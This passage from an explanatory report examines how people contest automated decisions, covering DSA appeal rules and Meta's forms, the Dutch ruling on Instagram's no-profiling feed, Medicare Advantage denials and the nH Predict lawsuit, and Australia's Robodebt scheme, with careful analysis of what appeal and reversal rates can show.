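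She also does not have to ask for the reasons, whereas the customer in the Austrian phone case spent years in court seeking similar information. Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to give the reasons with its decision and to disclose whether it used automated means.

The GDPR is stricter on two points, however. It normally gives a company one month to answer, while the DSA requires only "timely" handling. Article 22(3) also entitles the potter to human intervention, whereas Article 20 of the DSA requires supervision by staff. The DSA's ban on purely automated answers seems to mean that a person must consider each complaint, but the wording leaves room for a platform to argue that one employee can oversee software that answers thousands. If both laws cover her suspension, the potter can rely on both, but neither requires Instagram to restore her account while it considers her complaint.

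### Taking the dispute outside

Article 21 of the DSA comes close to providing the impartial reviewer that Sarra wanted for challenges under Article 22(3). It lets users take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Users choose the body and can go to it after an internal complaint or instead of one.

The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex disputes. It can charge the user at most a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes the platform nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

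These cost rules make small disputes worth pursuing. If the suspension costs the potter €300 in sales, she would be unwise to pay a lawyer €1,500, but she might well spend an evening on a €5 complaint. The platform also has a reason to settle obvious mistakes before they reach an outside body that would charge it for finding them.

The weakness of Article 21 is that the decisions are not binding. A platform must engage with the body in good faith, but it can refuse to restore the account even if the potter wins. She can then go to court, as she could have done at the beginning, and the independent opinion in her favour may help her case. Platforms also have to publish the share of these decisions that they carry out, so a platform that routinely ignored them would have to disclose that.

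### Appeal forms without a text box

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. On 24 October 2025 it announced preliminary findings on the form for reporting illegal content and the form for appealing against the platform's decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

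The reporting forms appeared to impose unnecessary steps and extra demands on users, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. The Commission also thought they contained dark patterns that could confuse and deter people. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that, in the Commission's view, many users gave up before finishing, so Meta never learned of the content and could not remove it.

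A report took between 11 and 20 clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of users gave up at each click. About 94% would get through two clicks, 72% through 11 and 54% through 20. Real users probably give up more often at a difficult question than at an ordinary button, but the calculation shows how a form can lose nearly half its users even if each step looks reasonable.

The appeal forms allegedly did not let users explain why they disagreed with a decision or attach evidence. Someone who had lost a Facebook page, for example, could not send documents proving that it was hers. The potter could have told Instagram that she objected, but she could not have explained that she had designed the bowls herself.

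An appeal form with nowhere to write is hard to reconcile with a system that is supposed to help people substantiate their complaints. It would also fail under Article 22(3), because a person could not use it to express her point of view. The GDPR is less clear about attachments, so a bank might offer a text box and tell applicants to send their payslips by post.

Meta denied that it had broken the DSA, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. Meta offered changes, and the Commission made them legally binding on 30 November 2026 without reaching a final decision on the forms. Meta avoided a fine and has until the end of March 2027 to comply.

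The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) sets out what the company promised:

| Form | Before | Meta's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting: reaching the tool | 11 to 20 clicks | Two clicks |
| Reporting: details | Users typed in information that Meta already had | Meta fills in the web address, and the name of anyone who has signed in |
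| Reporting: reasons | A legal explanation | A choice of common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods |
| Reporting: wording | Prompts to consult a lawyer first | No emotionally manipulative language |
| Appeal: explanation | None possible | A text box |
| Appeal: evidence | None possible | Up to three files |

Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from complaints that a post breaks Meta's own rules. The two clicks take a user to the reporting tool, where she still has to choose a category and send the report, which will presumably take a few more clicks.

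CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, the EU's technology chief said people "no longer need to click up to 20 times". That was premature, since Meta's four-month period had only just begun. The Commission also told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting.

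Three days later, the European Commission published new preliminary findings about scam advertisements. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had failed to give users adequate tools for reporting these advertisements. If the Commission confirms this, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The commitments on appeals cover what a user can send, but give much less detail about what happens to it afterwards. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the censorship-monitoring organisation Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and how much of the review will be automated. She also wants fixed deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Ströbele Romero suspects that Meta automates its handling of complaints as well as its original decisions.

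Dimitratou is right to ask these questions, because the attachments could make little difference if nobody opens them. The potter could send her sketches, her registration as a craftswoman and photographs of her kiln, and receive the same refusal. But the old form gave a conscientious reviewer almost no information. A text box and three files at least make a proper review possible, and a court or outside body could later ask Meta what it did with them.

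### What a reversal rate can show

The DSA requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse and how long they typically take. The share of complaints that succeed can be a badly wrong measure of how many mistakes a platform makes, though people often use it as one.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
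| Wrong removals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Appeals | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Reversals, all of them justified | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 50% | 10% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of wrong removals put right | 40% | 2% |

Both platforms made the same number of mistakes, and Platform A corrected 20 times as many as Platform B. Platform A nevertheless looks much less accurate, because half the appeals against its decisions succeed. Platform B's low reversal rate may be due to a poor appeal system, with a form that puts users off or reviewers who confirm almost everything.

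The published figures do not include the number of wrong removals, and it cannot be calculated from the number of appeals. To estimate it, someone would have to check a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody contested. If 50 out of 1,000 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%.

A reversal rate is still useful for some purposes. If half of all appeals succeed, a user with a decent case has good reason to appeal, and the platform can hardly dismiss appeals as a nuisance. If the rate rises from 20% to 45% in the month after a software update, while the number of appeals stays the same, the update has probably caused new mistakes, unless the platform also changed its reviewers or rules that month.

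The results of outside disputes need even more careful interpretation. Few people are likely to take a case that far, and those who do may be unusually determined or have stronger evidence than most. A body might also rule for a user because the platform never replied, which would be better evidence of how the platform cooperates than of whether its original decision was right. If users won 300 of 500 disputes, that 60% rate could not be applied to the millions of decisions that never reached an outside body.

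The campaign group Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. The account holders say their attempts to get redress under the DSA have been largely unsuccessful. These reports are good evidence that the problem exists and that the official route has failed some people. They cannot be used to estimate how common either is, because they aren't measured against a total number of cases and satisfied users have no reason to contact the organisation.

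### A choice of feed that did not last

Users can complain about a moderation decision after it is made, but the DSA lets them opt out of profiling in their feeds beforehand. Facebook and Instagram use recommender systems, software that selects and orders what each user sees, normally based on a profile of the user's interests and behaviour. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, such as a feed in date order. Software still arranges the posts in that version, so users who choose it opt out of profiling but not automation.

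Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred version of the feed at any time, directly and easily, in the part of the service where the posts appear. Article 25 bans designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election. Instagram's chronological feed was behind the logo and Facebook's was in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. Both apps went back to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app.

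On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom in urgent proceedings. The judge reasoned that selecting the no-profiling feed takes a deliberate act, so merely moving around the app cannot count as a decision to give it up. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's finding that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, the court held that the automatic reset was a prohibited dark pattern.

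This seems clearly right, because a user who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to opt out at least ten times a day, while someone who preferred the profiled feed never had to do anything. That design falls far short of what California calls symmetry in choice.

The court gave Meta two weeks to start preserving a user's choice of feed when they changed sections or closed and reopened the app. Within the same period, Meta also had to make the non-profiled feed directly and easily accessible where the court had found that it wasn't, including on Facebook's home page and in the sections for Reels, Meta's short videos. The court cited Meta's own comment sections as a model, since users there could simply switch between "For you" and "Latest".

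Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply fully, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands.

### Three months to change a setting

Meta had argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should end with the election. Fabbri points out that if both arguments had been accepted, Meta would never have had to comply, because the order would have lapsed before the changes were finished.

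Meta appealed quickly and asked the court to suspend the order until 31 January 2026. It said that the changes affected the core of both platforms, needed privacy and security testing, and had to pass checks by Apple and Google. On 28 October 2025, the day before the Dutch election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December. The court accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. Bits of Freedom had brought the case urgently because of the election, but the old design was still in place when people voted.

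Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users were to keep the old version until mid-March while the company dealt with technical faults.

By the main appeal, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest that finding in full proceedings. It mainly argued that the matter was no longer urgent. On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) rejected that argument because the case concerned a continuing violation and users' freedom to gather information. The judges noted that 4% was a small share but a significant number of people.

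The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original limit after 50 days, and could then have kept the old design without owing anything more under that order. It would reach the new limit after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million, equal to 1,000 days of penalties, but the court considered that unnecessary for the time being.

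It was still unsettled in August whether Meta owed any of this money. If only six late days count, the penalty is €600,000. If Meta did not fully comply until the last 4% of users had the new setting, about 74 days count and the penalty is around €7.4 million.

Bits of Freedom lost some smaller points on appeal. It had argued that a small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram did not make it clear enough that another feed existed. The judges thought most people would recognise the arrow as a menu symbol. They may be right about experienced users, but the arrow shows only that there is a menu, and users have to open it to discover that they can avoid profiling.

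The court left a more important complaint undecided because Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific claim to it. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), people who chose the other feed lost direct access to features such as private messages. An opt-out that makes the rest of the app worse is not a free choice in any ordinary sense, and it can discourage people from using it even if the setting is easy to find and never resets.

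### Checking the setting, and using it

Bits of Freedom then spent months testing the apps, with help from users and technical experts. Testing was difficult because Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different designs to different groups, so a tester who saw the old menu could not tell whether it was a fault, an experiment or a violation. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Meta appeared to be following all the orders.

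Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In March a spokesperson told Reuters that the company was confident it complied with the DSA. Fabbri thinks a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rules apply throughout the EU, while a win for Meta might bring the old feed back to the Netherlands. The Commission has not yet issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3).

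Unlike Article 22(3), the feed rules give people a choice before the software acts and specify where they must be able to find it. The Dutch court added that the choice must last. If a bank's app let customers tick "I want a person to decide" but cleared the box whenever they logged out, Article 22(3) would not forbid it. The DSA would not help those customers either, because it applies to online platforms and not to a bank's own lending, and its ban on manipulative design excludes practices that the GDPR already covers.

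Letting users choose how their feed is sorted is much easier than letting customers choose whether a person or an automated system decides their application. Sorting posts by date takes Meta almost no extra staff time, though it may reduce advertising revenue, while an employee must read the application of every customer who ticks the bank's opt-out box. The DSA's feed rules are therefore a good model for designing an opt-out, but weak evidence that lenders could afford to offer one.

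It is also unclear how many people want the choice. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri ends by asking whether people who gain more control over their feeds will use it.

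## Denied care in Medicare Advantage and how few people appeal

When private Medicare insurers in the United States refuse to cover treatment, patients or their doctors appeal roughly one refusal in nine, and about four in five of those appeals succeed. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024, private companies provide that insurance under contract. The GDPR does not protect these patients, but their insurers must report denials and appeals to the government. These reports cover millions of cases and are a rare measure of how often people use a right to challenge a decision.

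### Prior authorisation and the stages of appeal

Prior authorisation means that an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. A doctor or hospital sends a request, and the insurer approves it, refuses it or approves part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Insurers use prior authorisation to avoid paying for unnecessary care. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, an analysis by the American health policy research organisation KFF, 95% of Medicare Advantage members in 2026 belong to plans that require approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. These facilities provide nursing and therapy, often after a hospital stay.

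A patient who receives a denial can ask the insurer to reconsider, or her doctor can ask for her. If the insurer upholds its decision, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This removes a step at which tired or discouraged patients might drop out.

The procedure is different when an insurer stops paying for care that has already begun. A patient in a nursing facility can appeal to an independent Quality Improvement Organization, ask it to reconsider, and then seek hearings before an administrative law judge and the Medicare Appeals Council. The early stages can be quick. Carol Clemens, a patient in Minnesota, received an answer within about a day, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in her later lawsuit against her insurer. The complaint also cites a hospital executive who said the whole process can take two and a half years.

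Few patients can wait that long. In 2023, traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, paid $16,000 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility. A patient who stays while she appeals may have to pay a bill like that herself if she loses. If she goes home instead, she misses the care even if she later wins.

### How many people appeal

The latest full count is in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

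| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Denials appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Denials overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Denials not appealed | About 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials. The insurers' reports do not separate decisions by employees from decisions by software, so the figures measure how people respond to a refusal, not how often AI makes mistakes.

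The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Part of the gap may come from differences in which services need approval or in how readily doctors appeal. Still, a patient's chance of having a denial reconsidered seems to depend a good deal on her insurer.

Insurers now have to publish certain prior authorization percentages on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the 2025 figures for the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers. On average, they denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials.

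The denial rates of 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025 can't be compared directly because they are averaged differently. The 2024 figure counts every request equally, while the 2025 figure gives more weight to insurers with more members. In 2024 UnitedHealth received one request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received three per member and denied 4.2%. Weighting by membership gives UnitedHealth's high rate more influence, so the average would rise even if neither company had changed anything.

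Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025, so nobody can update the 11.5% from these figures. A company that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about software and denied care in Medicare Advantage concerns UnitedHealth, one of the programme's two largest insurers. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the company in federal court in Minnesota over a tool called nH Predict. More patients and families have since joined the suit, and the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the same position.

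According to the complaint, nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and when she should go home. It compares her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted period ended, regardless of what the patient's doctors advised. They also allege that managers wanted stays to be within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined employees who deviated from it.

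One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing care from 1 to 20 July 2022 and then stopped. His family appealed without success and, according to the complaint, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the dates of coverage and that there were appeals on his behalf, but denies ignoring his medical records.

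The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) claims that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both figures have circulated widely, but they need careful reading. The plaintiffs alleged the 90% figure "upon information and belief", which means they believed it but had not yet proved it. It refers to the share of *appealed* denials that were later reversed, as the insurance critic Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, so it is not an error rate for the software.

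The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of plans that people buy under the Affordable Care Act, not Medicare Advantage. KFF's appeal rate for Medicare Advantage is more than 50 times as high. But that rate covers prior authorisation for all kinds of care, so neither figure shows how many nursing home patients appealed when UnitedHealth stopped paying.

UnitedHealth denies both allegations. It told InsuranceNewsNet that coverage decisions are made only by medical directors, "not by AI" (*Minnesota judge*). A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, described the tool to Becker's as a guide to what help a patient may need in the facility and at home (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

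The judge dismissed most of the claims, several because federal Medicare law overrides them. The plaintiffs can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty of good faith. The company's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case now depends on whether they did. The Amsterdam judges had to decide a similar question about Uber's risk team, although under a different law.

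In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The magistrate judge expressly left for later the question of whether the tool determines coverage. She also accepted the company's evidence that it does not use nH Predict for care in inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, which may weaken the complaints of plaintiffs denied that care.

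Her order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict tool in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account but does not prove it, since UnitedHealth may have changed other policies in the same years.

By September the parties were arguing about damages and procedure. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs describe one measure of damages as the amount customers overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth won permission to respond with the "filed rate" doctrine, which generally stops courts from questioning prices filed with a regulator. The company also argues that some plaintiffs never completed the appeals process. But according to the trade site Distilinfo, the judge had already waived that requirement because he thought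 further appeals would be futile.

A trial is at least a year away. In May, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) asked both sides to propose extensions (*Minute Entry*). No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made the denials, or how many of them were wrong.

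### What happens to 1,000 wrong denials

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the patient gets through every step:

*Wrong denials corrected = wrong denials made × share of patients who learn they can appeal × share of those who start × share of those who finish × share of those who succeed.*

Suppose insurers wrongly deny care to 1,000 people, and 12% of them complete an appeal. This share and the others below are invented, but 12% is close to KFF's figure of 11.5% for all denials.

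| Step | Share | Patients left | Corrected if this share rises by 10 points | Corrected if it rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn they can appeal | 60% | 600 | 112 | 160 |
| Start an appeal | 25% | 150 | 134 | 384 |
| Finish it | 80% | 120 | 108 | 120 |
| Succeed | 80% | 96 | 108 | 120 |

Appeals correct 96 of the 1,000 mistaken denials. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 120, because the other 880 patients never submit a complete appeal. Getting patients to start an appeal matters most in this example, because the largest share drops out at that step.

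The result depends on how the losses divide between the first two steps, which KFF's figures do not measure. If only 20% of patients learned that they could appeal and 75% of those started, the total would still be 96. Telling everyone would then raise it to 480, while persuading every informed patient to start would raise it only to 128. An insurer that wanted to help would need to know which problem it had, because it should rewrite its denial letters if patients don't know they can appeal, but make appealing easier if they know and don't start.

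The steps also affect one another, because people who appeal only after encouragement may have weaker cases or less energy. Suppose the share of patients who start an appeal doubles to 50%, but only 60% of the additional patients finish and 60% of those succeed. They add 54 corrections instead of 96. The total of 150 is still more than perfect reviewers could achieve with the old number of appeals.

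Preventing mistakes would be better than any of this. If insurers made 100 fewer wrong denials, more people would benefit than the 96 who get help through the appeal system, and they would not have to wait or fill in a form.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The 81% success rate for appeals is not a reliable estimate of the error rate among all denials, because people choose which denials to appeal. The same problem applies to complaints to Facebook and Instagram. A busy doctor is more likely to appeal when the insurer has overlooked an obvious test result than when the request was doubtful from the start.

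In KFF's counts, 81% of appealed denials were overturned, but 3.6 million denials were never appealed. The counts are therefore consistent with a very wide range of error rates across all denials. Assuming that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the error rate is about 9% if all the unappealed denials were correct and about 98% if they were all mistaken.

Other evidence suggests, though far from conclusively, that the true figure is not at the bottom of that range. Between 2019 and 2024 the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded every year. If people had been appealing only the most blatant mistakes, the success rate would probably have fallen noticeably as more people appealed. But insurers' denials may have got worse over the same period, which would have hidden the fall.

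A low appeal rate can coincide with a relatively low reversal rate. In traditional Medicare, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. In Medicare Advantage, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate in 2024 and the lowest reversal rate, at 51%. These comparisons are rough, because traditional Medicare requires approval for far fewer services and Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals.

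A reversal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If a clinic forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both times. Either way, the patient had to wait for care she was entitled to.

Reviewers' incentives can also affect the overturn rate. In 2025, insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 47% in the private plans of Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Unlike Medicare Advantage, Medicaid has no automatic outside review. KFF reports that government inspectors have suggested insurers may review an appeal more carefully when they know an independent reviewer will see it next. That is plausible, although UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid without automatic outside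 review.

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case are also an unusual group, because people who win quickly and get their care have little reason to sue. Several of the plaintiffs lost appeals, but that doesn't refute their claim that over 90% of denials are reversed. Nor can a high reversal rate prove that the software is usually wrong.

### Who gives up

The published figures show how many denials people don't appeal, but not whether those people are older, poorer or sicker than the ones who do. There is little evidence on why they don't appeal. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a billing company's summary of earlier KFF work, suggests that many members are unaware of their right to appeal or find the process intimidating. It also mentions a survey in which many people did not know how to file an appeal. This suggests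 that people drop out at the first two steps, but doesn't show how many drop out at each.

Some people may also have good reasons not to appeal. A patient might accept that her doctor asked for too much, or take a cheaper treatment that works just as well. The difficulty of appealing therefore may not explain all 3.6 million unappealed denials.

The patients' stories in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but they show how appealing can wear someone down. Glennette Kell could not walk after knee surgery when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing facility in September 2023. She appealed and won, but by then she had received a second denial for the following period, and a third notice came nine days later. She lost her next two appeals and paid about $10,000 herself. When she had another operation that November, her doctor again recommended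 a nursing facility, but she went home because she expected more denials.

Kell knew she could appeal, did so and won, but the insurer still ended her coverage within weeks. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth deliberately issues new denials after successful appeals, which the company denies. Either way, counting Kell's first appeal as a corrected mistake would overstate what she gained.

Darlene Buckner was recovering from heart surgery when she was refused care in a nursing facility. A hospital case worker filed her appeal that day and won it the next. But Buckner had already gone home and needed a new referral, so she did not enter the facility until four days later. According to the complaint, the delay caused complications that sent her back to hospital. In another case, the patient's wife, a physician, telephoned UnitedHealth and eventually persuaded it to approve his rehabilitation.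 Few patients have a spouse who is a doctor, and someone recovering from a stroke may be unable to argue with an insurer at all.

### Appeals drafted by AI

Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health use language models to draft appeal letters from a patient's denial and medical details. The patient can then correct the letter and send it. This could help people who would otherwise be stopped by a blank page or an unfamiliar medical term. In the example of 1,000 wrong denials, if such a tool raised the share of people who start an appeal from 25% to 40%, and the share of those who finish from 80% to 95%, appeals would correct 182 mistakes instead of 96.

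A drafting tool wouldn't help the 400 patients who never learn that they can appeal, unless the denial letter or a doctor's office pointed them to the tool. It also can't supply a missing scan, and language models sometimes invent medical studies. A reviewer who notices one invented study may doubt the rest of the letter, so someone who knows the case should read the draft before the patient sends it.

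A high success rate among the software's users would not show that it helped them, because people who seek it out may be more determined or have stronger cases than other patients. To test whether it helps, a hospital could offer the software to a random half of its patients with denials and compare how many in each half eventually received the care.

More appeals would also give reviewers more work. In 2024 insurers upheld about 91,000 denials on appeal, and those cases went to independent review. If the number of appeals doubled, and insurers upheld the denial in 40% of the additional ones because those cases were weaker, independent reviewers would receive about 280,000 cases, three times as many. Patients with urgent cases might then wait longer because reviewers would also have to handle appeal letters that took only a minute to generate.

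The insurers' own workload looks more manageable. If a review takes half an hour, the 470,000 appeals of 2024 required about 130 full-time reviewers across the industry. Reviewing all 4.1 million denials would require about 1,140, which is expensive but feasible for companies that insure 33 million people. The greater danger is that insurers let software answer the letters and have an employee approve each answer in seconds.

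An insurer could also reduce appeals by asking the doctor for a missing document, such as a scan, before it refuses the request. The patient would then not have to write a letter, or use a language model to write one, to get the document into the file.

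## Robodebt and the burden of correcting a government's figures

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients of owing money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, the department asked people for missing income records before it demanded money. If they did not reply, its software estimated the missing income, usually incorrectly. The fullest account of the scheme is the public inquiry's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

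### How a tax record became a debt

Under Australian law, welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole tax year. The department had long compared these totals with the income people declared to it, but it used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required their employers to supply detailed pay records.

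Robodebt replaced most of that work with software. The department planned to cover 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, and later added more years. The Commission's overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, describes the process:

1. Software compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to her and told her to explain the difference online.
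3. On the online portal, she could confirm the employer's total or enter other details.
4. If she did not reply, confirmed the total or could not explain the difference, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
5. If this averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the software recorded a debt, often with a 10% penalty, and the department set about recovering it.

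Suppose a fruit picker earns A$26,000 during ten fortnights of harvest and nothing in the other 16 fortnights of the year. She claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight only when she has no work, and truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | Ten fortnights of harvest | 16 fortnights without work |
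|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,600 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $50 | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

The software records an overpayment of 16 × $450, or $7,200. With the penalty, the department demands $7,920 from someone who owes nothing.

Averaging would have been accurate for an office worker with the same pay every fortnight. It would also have worked for the picker if her employer had reported the exact dates of the harvest, but employers only had to report the tax year. An expert who wrote a report for the Commission adds in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

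The department had good reason to expect false debts. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not measure the size of the differences, but it should have ruled out averaging as proof of a debt.

### Why people could not correct the figure

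The picker could have cleared herself by entering her pay for each fortnight, but this correction process was easy to get wrong. If she confirmed that she had earned $26,000, which was true, the software would average that figure and record the debt, and the portal gave no warning of this.

She would also have needed old evidence. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help, and some people did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on welfare. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded the records from employers itself.

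Many people never got as far as looking for payslips. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to force people to respond online, and told staff to send callers back to the website. The portal sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and sometimes stopped working. The debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the amount.

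A whistleblower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

Meanwhile, the department began collecting the debts. People still on benefits had 28 days to agree a repayment plan before the department automatically withheld part of their payments. It could take former recipients' tax refunds, wages and savings, and stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country. It also hired debt collectors on commission, and some people first learned of their debt from these collectors. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had died by suicide after becoming subject to the scheme.

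The Commission recommended that the department generally stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, a pause that Article 22 of the GDPR does not require.

### The government's defence and the Commission's answer

The department's main defence was that people had a fair chance to correct the record. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, from a Senate inquiry, quotes the department as saying that recipients had "the opportunity to clarify the information" and provide evidence. Officials also said that they used averaging only as a "last resort", that averaging relied on the best evidence available, and that they had not changed how they assessed income.

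This defence has some merit. A government has to protect public money, and it cannot leave a case open forever because someone ignores a letter. The Commission also accepted that averaging can be legitimate when other evidence, such as the person's own confirmation, shows that her income was regular.

The Commission answered that the law required actual fortnightly income, and that an average did not become proof merely because nobody had supplied anything better. The picker's annual total may be the best evidence in her file, but it cannot show whether she worked in a particular fortnight. The department also used averaging routinely rather than as a last resort. About 60% of people in the 2015 pilot did not respond, so the department could have predicted that it would average most people's incomes. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the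 first online version of the scheme.

The claim that nothing had changed was simply false, since officers used to investigate a mismatch before anyone raised a debt.

The department also pointed out that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics described the remaining 20% as the error rate. Both sides were using the wrong measure, because the 80% included debts that the software had created by averaging the income of people who did not reply. The scheme would therefore have looked more successful if its letters had reached fewer people.

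### The same rule in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar rule for people who didn't reply, in a system called MiDAS. If a claimant's answers conflicted with her employer's, the software sent her a questionnaire. If it registered no reply within 10 days, it automatically recorded a finding of fraud, according to Michigan Public (2015). The Associated Press (2017) reported that a class action alleged the questions went to online accounts where people never saw them. People had 30 days to contest the finding before the state could start taking their wages or tax refunds to collect up to four times the amount involved.

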